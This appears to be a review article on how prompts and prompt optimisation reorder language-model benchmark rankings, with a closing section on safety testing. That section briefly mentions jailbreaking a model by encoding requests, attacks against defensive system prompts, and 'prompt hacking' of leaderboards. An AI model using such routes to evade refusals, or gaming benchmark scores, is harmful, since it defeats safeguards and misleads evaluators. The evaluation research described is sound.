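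Two of the eight results have defects. The database-query task had only 56 examples. The search used 54 of them, and the test set contained all 56, so model E's rise from fourth place to first on that task may be partly due to scoring it on examples used to tune it. In the appendix, the MMLU rows repeat the GSM8K figures in every column except the first. According to the text, B is the best model on MMLU after tuning, but in the printed rows it is D. The printed rows also give a tau of 0.20, not the published 0.40. Most likely, the table contains a copying mistake and the published tau was calculated from the correct scores. Without these two tasks the mean tau is 0.25, so the main result doesn't depend on them.

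A more general weakness is that Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search only once, and some searches clearly failed. On the public tasks, they also used MIPRO to optimise instructions and exemplars together. Model C scored 92.7% on GSM8K with random exemplars and 82.3% with the optimised ones. A buyer who saw only the optimised score would have rejected C because of a bad search. Because the models are anonymous, nobody outside the team can repeat the experiment.

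### Swaps that survive the error bars

Aali and colleagues named their models and used larger test sets. They started from HELM's default prompt, without exemplars or chain-of-thought, and compared it with four alternatives, two of which involved a search. With the best of the five prompts for each model, scores rose by about 6 points on average, and the order changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Three of the changes show how much the word "changed" can cover. The scores are in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals:

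| Benchmark | Model | Default prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini | 77.1 ± 3.1 | 78.4 ± 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 ± 2.7 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0 ± 2.3 | 84.2 ± 2.3 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 81.1 ± 2.4 | 90.7 ± 1.9 |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini | 34.0 ± 2.9 | 34.7 ± 3.0 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 ± 2.5 | 35.3 ± 3.0 |

On MMLU-Pro, Claude went from 0.8 points behind to 2.2 points ahead, but both gaps were within the error bars. On GSM8K, GPT-4o trailed Gemini by 2.9 points with the default prompt, which wasn't quite significant. With optimised prompts it led by 6.5 points and the intervals were well apart, so there was a clear winner only after optimisation. The result on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patients' notes, is probably the most important of the three. With the default prompt,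 o3 Mini appeared to be far better than Claude, but its 13-point lead disappeared with better prompts, and the final order was too close to call.

The main weakness is that Aali and colleagues picked each model's best prompt by its score on the final test items. This inflates the scores a little and favours models whose scores vary more between prompts. Comparing the models under a single method avoids this problem. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o still leads Gemini on GSM8K, by 90.7% to 83.1%. On MMLU-Pro, Claude's lead over o3 Mini grows to 3.5 points with chain-of-thought and 4.5 with MIPROv2, because o3 Mini did best with a plain prompt that only changed the format. The intervals also leave out the variation between searches, because there was only one search per method.

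The choice of optimiser can affect rankings as much as the decision to optimise. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o was fifth of the six models with the default prompt. With prompts optimised by GEPA, it came third, ahead of Gemini by 73.2% to 69.5%. With each model's best prompt from the main experiment, Gemini was ahead again, by 75.4% to 71.1%.

The overall ranking, however, did not change. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the order was o3 Mini, Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B, both with the default prompt and with the best method for each model. The scores did move closer together, and the gap between first and last shrank from 23.1 points to 12.8, mostly because Qwen3 4B improved. It started 19.8 points behind Llama on MMLU-Pro and ended level with it, although Llama is about 18 times its size. Tuning the prompts could therefore still change which model a buyer would choose for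 a single task.

### Results with newer models

Karpo and Chernodub studied a task in which a model must fix the errors in a sentence and leave everything else alone. The score, F0.5, combines the share of a model's edits that are correct with the share of errors it fixes, giving more weight to the first. The default prompt only asked for a corrected version of the sentence. A more detailed prompt, also the same for every model, asked for minimal edits, listed 25 types of error and included eight examples. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, guided by a researcher, then tuned this prompt separately for four of the cheaper models, trying about a hundred candidates for each. The three most expensive models each used the prompt tuned for a smaller model from the same family.

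These are the results on CoNLL-2014, a standard test set for this task:

| Model | Default prompt | Shared detailed prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.8 | 66.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.3 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.1 | 55.0 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52.0 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.7 | 60.9 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.3 | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 65.5 |

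With the default prompt, a small open model beats GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is second to last. With tuned prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro is first and the small model is last. The order reverses in 13 of the 21 pairs of models, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.24.

The prompts were not the only cause of this. With the default prompt, each model corrected one sentence at a time. For the other two columns it received between 5 and 60 sentences at once, and larger batches made the models edit more conservatively. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the prompt better, because each model's batch size is the same in both. Tau is then 0.33, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still moves from fifth to first. But the top six tuned scores are within 2.7 points of one another and come from single runs, so first place is far from certain. It is much safer to conclude that the default ranking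 was a very poor guide to how well these models can correct grammar.

In the chess study, all models started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." They also received the position and a list of legal moves, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move of the solution. Lesort and colleagues divided 1,118 puzzles equally into tuning and test sets, used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the optimiser model, and ran almost every combination of optimiser and model three times. Only the top three places changed. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

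| Prompt | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 26.3 | 31.7 | 31.9 |
| GEPA | 27.0 | 31.5 | 32.2 |
| COPRO (rewrites instructions) | 29.1 | 31.0 | 31.9* |
| Bootstrapped exemplars | 32.4 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| MIPROv2 | 33.0 | 30.1 | 29.9 |
| BFRS | 33.2 | 31.7* | 30.6 |
| SIMBA (adds rules and exemplars) | 33.9 | 31.7* | 32.7 |

An asterisk means that all three searches failed to beat the default prompt and returned it.

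Flash Lite comes first with four of the optimisers and third with the other two. With GEPA, which had the highest median gain in the study, the top model is the same as with the default prompt. Flash Lite's best score is only 1.2 points above Muse Spark's, and the standard error from the choice of puzzles alone is about 2 points per model, so the new winner is uncertain. It is much clearer that Flash Lite closed a gap of more than 5 points. That could matter a lot to a buyer, since a thousand calls with the default prompt cost $0.17 with Flash Lite, $1.68 with Muse Spark and $1.92 with Luna.

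Repeated searches make this study more reliable than the other three, but it has weaknesses. Each optimiser ran with its recommended settings, so the search budgets were unequal. The best optimiser for each model is again defined as the one with the highest test score. Four of the eight models, including Luna and Muse Spark, had no significant gain from any optimiser.

Lesort and colleagues also tested whether models that got better at puzzles played better chess. They took the three strongest models with a significant gain on the puzzles and had each play up to ten moves against the chess engine Stockfish, three times from each of ten starting positions. They measured how much worse each move was than the engine's best move. The average loss fell slightly for all three models, but none of the changes was significant. The two weaker models of the three were checkmated less often (one in 6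 games out of 30 instead of 9, the other in 9 instead of 14), which might be a real improvement that the experiment was too small to confirm. For now, there is no good evidence that the change in the puzzle ranking helps predict which model would win a game.

### Prompts tuned for another model

Karpo and Chernodub also checked how well a tuned prompt works on other models, by giving each of their four tuned prompts to all four models. They scored the results on the sentences they had used to develop the prompts:

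| Prompt tuned for | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular model | 50.7 | 55.8 | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.3 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42.2 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.5 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.6 | 54.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 |

Every model did best with its own prompt. The choice of prompt can also change which model ranks first, since Sonnet leads with Sonnet's prompt and Gemini leads with Gemini's. The test somewhat exaggerates the advantage of a model's own prompt, because it uses the sentences on which that prompt was the best of about a hundred. The wording of Gemini's prompt does not fully explain why Qwen3-8B's performance collapsed with it, since the model received 15 sentences at a time with that prompt and only 5 with its own. But the prompts often helped other models.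 Sonnet and Gemini both did better with each of the other models' three prompts than with the shared prompt.

Results from other tasks are just as mixed. In the chess study, 31 of 49 transfers raised the new model's score, 16 lowered it and 2 had no effect. The prompt for Flash Lite, which produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. A prompt for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from the legal moves instead of writing text, raised the scores of all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, which was more than any search on DeepSeek itself achieved. Lesort and colleagues chose the prompts to transfer by their scores on the same test puzzles, so the count of successes may be slightly too high.

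*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) transferred prompts between every combination of 11 models and tested them on 400 items from ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Most transfers had no effect or lowered accuracy, which fell by 1.4% on average. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) got better results when it tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks and gave them to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The tuned prompts usually beat the starting prompts on these two models, though by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse.

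Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, found gains and losses from the same prompts. The models estimated the probabilities of future events. On the 230 test questions, a model that always answered 50% would score 0, and one that matched the platform's community forecast would score 38.8. Wilson first ran a separate search for each of three models. These are the scores with 90% intervals, where "tuned prompt" means the one that did best on the tuning questions:

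| Model | Default prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 ± 3.9 | 16.3 ± 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 ± 6.3 | 21.5 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 ± 8.0 | 0.4 ± 7.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 leads GPT-4.1 by 5.3 points before prompt tuning and trails by about the same amount afterwards, but the intervals overlap both times. Wilson then gave the two best prompts for GPT-4.1 to other models. Both prompts scored above the default on GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, which come from the same developer as GPT-4.1, but below it on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Wilson calls the findings preliminary, and only some of the differences look significant.

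*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* cites a 2024 study by Voronov and colleagues in which the best templates failed to transfer even between models of the same family. It also cites 2024 work by Cao and colleagues, who measured how far models agree on which prompts are best. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order for every model).

The evidence doesn't support a general rule about when a prompt optimised for one model will work on another. Such a prompt is easy to test if a firm just needs a better one, but it is a bad choice for ranking models, because one model gets a prompt made for it while the rest get a prompt made for a competitor.

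### How favourable prompts can move a leaderboard

If prompts affect the order this much, a developer can raise a model's place on a leaderboard by choosing them well. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured how far a model can rise this way. They studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find other texts with a similar meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text. The software behind MTEB, the main family of benchmarks for embedding models, lets a model's developer supply that instruction.

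Kostiuk and Evenevoldsen tested six small open models on 11 tasks. Three language models wrote about 40 short prompts for each task, and the researchers checked that the prompts were coherent and relevant. They then recalculated the leaderboard with different prompts, giving each model points for its place on each task. bge-large rose from fifth to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst, including bge-small, which was last with default prompts.

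The second result is an upper limit, because a developer can't choose its competitors' prompts on a public leaderboard. A developer could do so in a paper or a product announcement, where one party runs every model. The first result is the realistic one for a leaderboard, and it required only choosing from 40 ordinary sentences, without a prompt optimiser. None of the study's scenarios gives every model its best prompt, so the study doesn't show how the models would rank in a fair comparison.

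For most of the models, the published score was above the median of their scores across the prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call the selective reporting of a favourable prompt "prompt hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that worked. Like p-hacking, it can happen unintentionally, when a developer tries several prompts during development and submits the best one. Prompt sensitivity also varied a lot between tasks. A typical score varied by 2–6% of its mean across prompts, but for the BGE models this reached 30–45% on some tasks. The models in the study have at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive.

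Aali and colleagues worry that their findings could encourage this kind of gaming. They suggest that leaderboards standardise prompt families, report search budgets or summarise scores over several prompts. It seems that leaderboards should at least require search budgets to be disclosed.

### Comparisons in which the order held

Other studies found that the prompt mattered less than the model. One of them, *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), had six models grade the research quality of 2,780 health and life science articles from their titles and abstracts. It used 58 similar prompts and measured how well each model's grades correlated with those of one expert. These are the results for five of the models:

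| Model | Worst prompt | Mean | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Magistral | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The paper concludes that the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of prompt. GPT-4.1-mini is first and Magistral last in every column. The middle of the table is less stable, since Llama 4 Scout is fourth on the mean and second with its best prompt. Prompts that worked well on the sixth model, Gemma 3, tended to work badly on GPT-4.1-mini, with a correlation of −0.60 or −0.68 depending on how GPT-4.1-mini's grades were read. So the best prompts can differ greatly between models without much effect on the ranking, as long as the gaps between the models are larger than the effects of the prompts.

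*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German benchmark for public administration, found the same pattern with more models. The researchers had 15 models summarise 850 EU legal documents with three prompts, from generic to very specific. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 between prompts, or 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The average tau between prompts was 0.68. Some models moved by up to seven places, but mostly in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, and the top and bottom groups stayed apart. Dalerci and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers.

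Neither study tuned a prompt for each model. A search can find prompts outside a fixed set, so these results may understate how much tuning would change the order. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested how well models detect made-up citations, used a search method called GEPA to tune the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 200 examples. The search helped, but Claude Opus 4.7 with the default prompt still caught far more made-up citations at a similar rate of false alarms. In the chess study, too, a model with the default instruction beat the tuned ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote the prompts, solved 55.4% of the puzzles that way, while the best tuned model solved 33.9%.

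Some reversals also disappear with a better scorer. Hua and colleagues compared rankings of four open models under 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, the average rank correlation between templates was 0.30 when software compared the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.92 when a judging model read the responses. On harder, graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so a better scorer doesn't always make rankings stable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that stability depends on the task. With five paraphrased prompts, the order of four models never changed on the conversation test MT-Bench, but tau was only 0.18 on the reading comprehension test SQuAD v2. Each task had only 100 items, so noise probably explains part of the low tau.

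### When to expect a different order

Some models gain far more from tuning than others. In the study by Aali and colleagues, average gains ranged from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B, and in the chess study they ranged from zero to 7.6 points. Tuning each model's prompt could therefore very likely reverse a lead of a few points on a single task, even when the test set is large enough to make that lead statistically significant.

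Larger leads can disappear too, usually because the default prompt suits one of the models particularly badly. Model A's 66.4% on OpenbookQA, when every other model was above 94%, should make an evaluator suspicious. So should any large gap on a calculation task where the default prompt doesn't ask for reasoning, as on MedCalc-Bench. Reading twenty or thirty of the trailing model's responses may reveal the problem, and takes much less effort than a prompt search.

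The order is more likely to hold when the models already score close to their limit with the default prompt, although nearly tied models can still swap places. It is also more likely to hold in an average over many tasks, and is quite unlikely to change when the models are in clearly different classes, like Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Weak models don't always gain more from optimised prompts than strong ones. Qwen3 4B, the weakest model that Aali and colleagues tested, gained the most, but the weakest model in the chess study gained almost nothing.

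A buyer with 15 candidates therefore doesn't need to run 15 prompt searches. A sensible plan would be to test every model with a reasonably detailed prompt that asks for reasoning where the task needs it, check any surprisingly low scores by hand, and then tune prompts only for the models within about 10 points of the leader. That margin is a judgement from a small number of studies. It should be wider if the only available prompt is as bare as the one in the grammar experiment, where Gemini 3.1 Pro started 12.5 points behind the leader and finished first.

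## Finding out what the better prompt changed

When a tuned prompt raises a model's score, the model may not have become any better at the task. The gain can have four causes, with different implications for ability:

- The answer became readable. The model was already giving right answers, but the scorer couldn't find them. The default score was too low, and the tuned score corrects it.
- The task became clearer. The model could do the work but had misunderstood the request. The tuned score is the better measure of ability, although the default score still shows what a user with an equally vague request would get.
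- The model reasoned for longer. It now solves more problems, at a cost in tokens and time. Another model might gain as much from the same extra tokens.
- The prompt supplied knowledge or habits peculiar to the benchmark, such as the order in which its answer key lists things. This kind of gain will probably disappear on another test of the same ability.

A single prompt often does several of these at once.

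### Cases from one appendix

Sadjoli and colleagues print some of their prompts and responses in full, so readers can check what changed. The problem about Tom's trees is an example of the first cause alone, because the model answered 91 with both prompts and the scorer had read 10.

The rise of Model A on OpenbookQA from 66.4% to 96.8% is probably similar. The scorer looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter. With the original instruction and a few random exemplars, each ending in a line such as "Answer: C", Model A scored 97.4%. A few elementary science questions can hardly have taught a leading commercial model much science, so the exemplars probably just showed it the format. When a search tuned the instruction and exemplars together, the score fell to 85.4%. In the failed response that Sadjoli and colleagues print, the model reasons its way to an option but never gives the letter. (The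 response is about fog and the question above it is about saving money, so one of them is misplaced.)

An optimised prompt can also cause scoring errors by leading the model to give too many answers. On an MMLU question, Model E treated the exemplars as questions and answered them before the real one. The scorer took the first "Answer:" it found, which belonged to an exemplar, and marked the response wrong.

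On the delivery notes, Model B's score rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. The default prompt had led the model to return "null", meaning no value, and the scorer correctly gave no marks for that. Model B could extract the values once it had a better instruction, so this gain comes mainly from the second cause, and a more tolerant scorer would not have revealed it. Sadjoli and colleagues give only one example document, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from nulls.

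The gain on the database-query task had more than one cause. With the default prompt, Model E returned valid data in the required format but put an explanation around it, which caused an error and a score of zero. With the tuned prompt, it returned only the data and scored 60%. Yet the first response named both data categories in the reference answer, along with a wrong one, while the second named only one of the two. The tuned prompt also required "Dimension Count", a term from the reference answer that isn't in the default prompt, and included two warnings of "a lower evaluation score". The tuned prompt is better for a firm whose database needs that term. But the gain is weak evidence that Model E is good at writing queries in general, especially because the prompt search had used most of the test items.

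The most doubtful improvement is on questions about product documentation, where GPT-4o scored the answers from one to five. One user asked how to save a quotation containing released items. With the default prompt, which included an instruction to answer only from the supplied text, Model B replied that the text explained how to accept a quotation, but not how to save one. With the tuned prompt, it wrote a long guide with definitions and offers of further help, and stated that there is no separate save step after release. Sadjoli and colleagues list this as an improvement, but the new response contradicts the reference answer, which is that the user can save after the release.

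### Gains from written reasoning

Aali and colleagues separated the effect of reasoning by adding one ingredient at a time. The structured template keeps the default instruction but puts it in DSPy's format. The last two columns also ask for chain-of-thought. These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Default | Structured template | Chain-of-thought | Full optimisation (mean of BFRS and MIPROv2) |
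|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| Average | 60.5 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.3 |

The models gained 5.8 points on average, and 4.8 of those came with the request for chain-of-thought reasoning. The exception is o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, which gained 2.3 points from the template and nothing more from chain-of-thought.

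The template had a small effect on average, but it changed some scores a lot, in both directions. On graduate-level science questions, it raised Llama's score from 40.4% to 55.8%, and adding chain-of-thought then gave no further improvement. On GSM8K, it lowered Gemini's score from 84.0% to 77.3%. A change of layout is more likely to affect readability or clarity than ability, but we can't tell which without a count of unreadable answers.

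In a more controlled test on the medical calculations of MedCalc-Bench, Aali and colleagues compared prompts with and without chain-of-thought, keeping the instructions and exemplars the same. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o's average rose from 19.9% to 26.8% and Qwen3 4B's from 8.7% to 21.7%. This is good evidence that the reasoning itself helped. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the usual explanation that writing out steps lets a model use more computation on problems that need more steps.

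How much a chain-of-thought prompt helps depends on what the model does without it. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models reason without being asked. They compared chain-of-thought with requested answers, where the prompt asks for only the final answer, and with forced answers, where the evaluator writes the opening of the reply and lets the model add at most 16 tokens. Even when a prompt told 29 open models not to show any working "under any circumstances", a third of their answers to arithmetic problems ran past 16 tokens.

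On competition mathematics, with its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max scored 2.7 points higher with a chain-of-thought prompt than when asked for the answer alone, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to give the answer alone. When asked for the answer alone, it still gave long answers to 79% of the questions. If those long answers already contain the benefit of reasoning, only 21% of the forced-answer gain should remain, and 16.0 × 0.21 = 3.4 points, which is close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. The choice of baseline reversed which model gained more in about one pair of models in five.

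Exemplars further complicate the comparison because they can make answers easier to read and also stop a model from reasoning. On GSM8K, five exemplars with answers but no working cut the share of long responses from 43.7% to 4.0%. They lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the models were free to write at length and raised it by 2.9 points when they were not.

### What is left for models that reason by default

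According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default, and users can no longer switch this reasoning off. A prompt that only tells such a model to think step by step adds little.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt contained just the question, another described an expert persona and a method, and the third told the model to answer with only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Switching off the reasoning phase lowered these models' scores by up to 8 points, so reasoning still mattered even though the prompt no longer controlled it.

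Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to help. But two small models that scored around 60% also showed no significant differences, though their results were too noisy to rule out an effect of two points. One of them had seemed to gain 17 points from the letter-only prompt on a separate test of 77 questions, but the gain did not recur on the larger set. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) likewise found frontier reasoning models much less sensitive to paraphrase than research on earlier models would suggest.

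A prompt can still help by stating a convention that the model can't work out by reasoning. In the grammar experiment by Karpo and Chernodub, GPT-5.4 gained about 16 points when the prompt asked for minimal edits and gave examples, though larger batches of sentences may account for part of the gain. Exam questions rarely depend on such conventions, which probably explains much of the difference between this result and Ku's.

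How a prompt steers the model's reasoning can matter too. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPilot*, searched for opening words to place at the start of a model's reasoning, and improved both its instruction following and the trade-off between accuracy and length. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* tested 60 associations between types of edit and gains on types of task, but only two remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Both concerned step-by-step tasks, such as joining the last letters of words. Gains on these tasks were about 6 points higher with edits that asked the model to monitor its own reasoning and about 6 points lower with edits that added irrelevant material.

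### The argument that prompt sensitivity is a scoring error

Unreadable answers may also explain much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research. Hua and colleagues tested this with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 templates per benchmark, comparing conventional scoring with scoring by a language model. The conventional methods compared the probabilities of the answer options on multiple-choice tests and applied fixed rules to written answers. For the alternative, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference answer and the response, and used it to check whether the two answers matched.

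On school science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with the conventional scorer, a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The conventional scorer can go wrong with a template that asks the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", because a bare letter is then an unlikely next word whichever option the model would choose. Newer training can't be the whole explanation for the judge's steadier results, since the standard deviation for the much older Llama 2 also fell, from 14.1 to 1.8 points. Good rules can work as well as a judge. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the rules accept equivalent algebraic expressions, the ranking of models was equally stable with both scorers.

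Three students checked 3,600 of the responses, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.92 (1 is perfect), but 0.67 for questions about stories.

This is strong evidence that bad scorers exaggerate prompt sensitivity, but the experiment has two limitations. First, on the multiple-choice tests, the judge read written responses in which a model could explain itself before choosing, while the probability scorer did not allow this. Some of the extra stability may therefore come from reasoning rather than from the scorer. Second, the average stays the same if changing the template loses some correct answers and gains as many others, but a user with one question may still get a different answer. According to the students, only 52% of the graduate-level science questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates, and 73% did over all six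 benchmarks.

Liu and Chu (2026) offer a partial reply in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, they found that the internal representations of prompts with the same meaning grow further apart as they pass through the layers. When they forced this difference to zero at one layer, sensitivity fell, so wording does affect the model itself. But they measured the probability of the next token, which can shift without changing the final answer, and Hua and colleagues are concerned with the final answer.

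In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions but kept the same template. Across 34 models and six benchmarks, scores fell significantly while rankings stayed fairly stable. They took the most probable token as the answer, the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. But the required format was the same before and after rewording, so the scoring alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Some of the fall could be because models had seen the original wording in training, or because paraphrases changed the meaning.

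Judging models are also sensitive to prompts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions reversed its majority preference between two responses in 5 of 20 cases. But choosing between two responses is harder than matching one to a reference answer, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on the school science questions when they changed the judging model. Questions of opinion have no reference answer to match. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites several studies in which models' answers to political and value questions changed with the order of the options, the labels or the wording.

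Hua and colleagues are therefore probably right about average scores on questions with a known answer, at least where models can write freely. Their result is a good reason to fix the scorer before starting a prompt search, but it doesn't show that wording no longer matters.

### A procedure for explaining a gain

An evaluator can separate most of the four causes with four checks, in this order:

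1. Count the unreadable answers under each prompt, including empty responses and ones that the token limit cut off.
2. Rescore all the responses with a tolerant scorer that doesn't know which prompt produced them.
3. Match the output length, by asking for reasoning in both prompts and setting the same limit.
4. Test both prompts on a fresh version of the task.

The first check is to look through the existing scores, which needs no new model runs and can expose serious faults. In the results of Lunardi and colleagues, six models have almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24% on four-option questions, where guessing would average 25%. The six include BLOOM-560m and the much larger Gemma 7B, whose next version scored 59%. The scoring program was probably extracting the same option number from all six models' answers on nearly every question.

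For the second check, a person should read a sample of the answers that only the tolerant scorer accepts. Ariel and colleagues did this, and their raters confirmed 98.1% of the sample. If the response is a program, the evaluator can avoid the problem by running it. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) scores generated programs by their output on fixed test numbers, without a text matcher or a judge.

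Matching length means counting hidden reasoning tokens as well as visible ones, and using the same effort setting. A long response is only a rough sign of reasoning. The length correction by Ariel and colleagues did not work on HotpotQA, where the answers are often long names.

A fresh version of the test should have new questions and, if possible, different conventions, which both prompts should state correctly. For the database task, the evaluator could rename "Dimension Count" and change the order of the fields. General advice in the tuned prompt should still help on the new version, but instructions fitted to the old answer key should not. Paraphrasing the old questions takes less work but leaves the old conventions in place.

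Suppose a model gains 20 points on 1,000 items. With the default prompt, 150 answers are unreadable and 120 of those are correct. With the tuned prompt, 10 are unreadable and 6 are correct. The checks might then give these invented results, in per cent:

| Test | Default prompt | Tuned prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scorer | 60.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| Tolerant scorer | 72.0 | 80.6 | 8.6 |
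| Tolerant scorer, matched reasoning | 77.6 | 80.6 | 3.0 |
| The same on a fresh version | 75.0 | 76.0 | 1.0 |

Readability accounts for 11.4 of the 20 points and longer reasoning for 5.6. The other 3 points come from a clearer task or from habits peculiar to the benchmark. Results on the fresh version suggest that the clearer task adds about 1 point and the habits about 2. But that split is little more than a guess, because each gain has a standard error of about 1 point if the two prompts give different results on a tenth of the items. The shares also depend on the order of the checks, because asking for reasoning can itself make answers harder to read.

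An evaluator comparing models needs to run the checks on each of them. If model B overtakes model A only with the original scorer, the optimised prompt may simply have made B's answers easier for that scorer to find. Formatting still matters to a firm whose software rejects badly formatted data, so the firm should look at the strict scores as well. For most other readers, the tolerant scores are the better guide to which model is more capable.

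## What prompt choice does to safety and security scores

On an ordinary benchmark a higher score is better, and an optimised prompt is one that raises it. In safety testing, the prompt an evaluator should look for depends on the type of test:

- A test of dangerous capability should show what a skilled attacker could get out of a model. The evaluator needs the prompt with the highest score, because a weak prompt makes the model look less dangerous than it is.
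- A test of safe behaviour should show how a model will act in use, for example whether it refuses harmful requests. It needs the deployment prompt, plus variations that make bad behaviour more likely. If the evaluator tunes the prompt until the model behaves well, the score flatters the model.
- A test of a defensive system prompt should show whether a firm's own instructions protect its product. The firm may tune them as much as it likes, provided it ships them, but the score then belongs to the model and the prompt together.

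*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and adds that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It mentions a system that consistently gave dangerous instructions when requests were written in an unusual code, a flaw discovered only after release. A test with the deployment prompt and ordinary wording would have missed this flaw.

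### Two models that change places

Suppose a firm is choosing between models A and B for a customer-service assistant. These invented results are percentages, and lower is safer in every row:

| Test | A | B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks solved, default prompt | 30 | 22 | B |
| Dangerous tasks solved, optimised prompt | 38 | 61 | A |
| Harmful requests answered, deployment prompt | 6 | 3 | B |
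| Harmful requests answered, least favourable of ten variations | 9 | 22 | A |
| Attacks that succeed, no defensive prompt | 20 | 30 | A |
| Attacks that succeed, with the firm's defensive prompt | 15 | 5 | B |

The second row matters most to a government deciding how closely to guard each model, and B is clearly the more dangerous one there. The other tests matter more to the firm, and B looks better on them as long as nobody changes the wording. B does better in the last row only with this particular defensive prompt, and A might do as well with a prompt written for it.

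The rows can also be combined to estimate how often harmful requests bring real help. If a model's refusals are unrelated to its ability, this is the share of harmful requests it answers times the share it can solve. With the deployment prompt, that is 0.06 × 0.38 = 2.3% for A and 0.03 × 0.61 = 1.8% for B. With the least favourable variation, it is 3.4% for A and 13.4% for B. So B is slightly safer than A with the deployment prompt, but about four times as dangerous with the least favourable variation.

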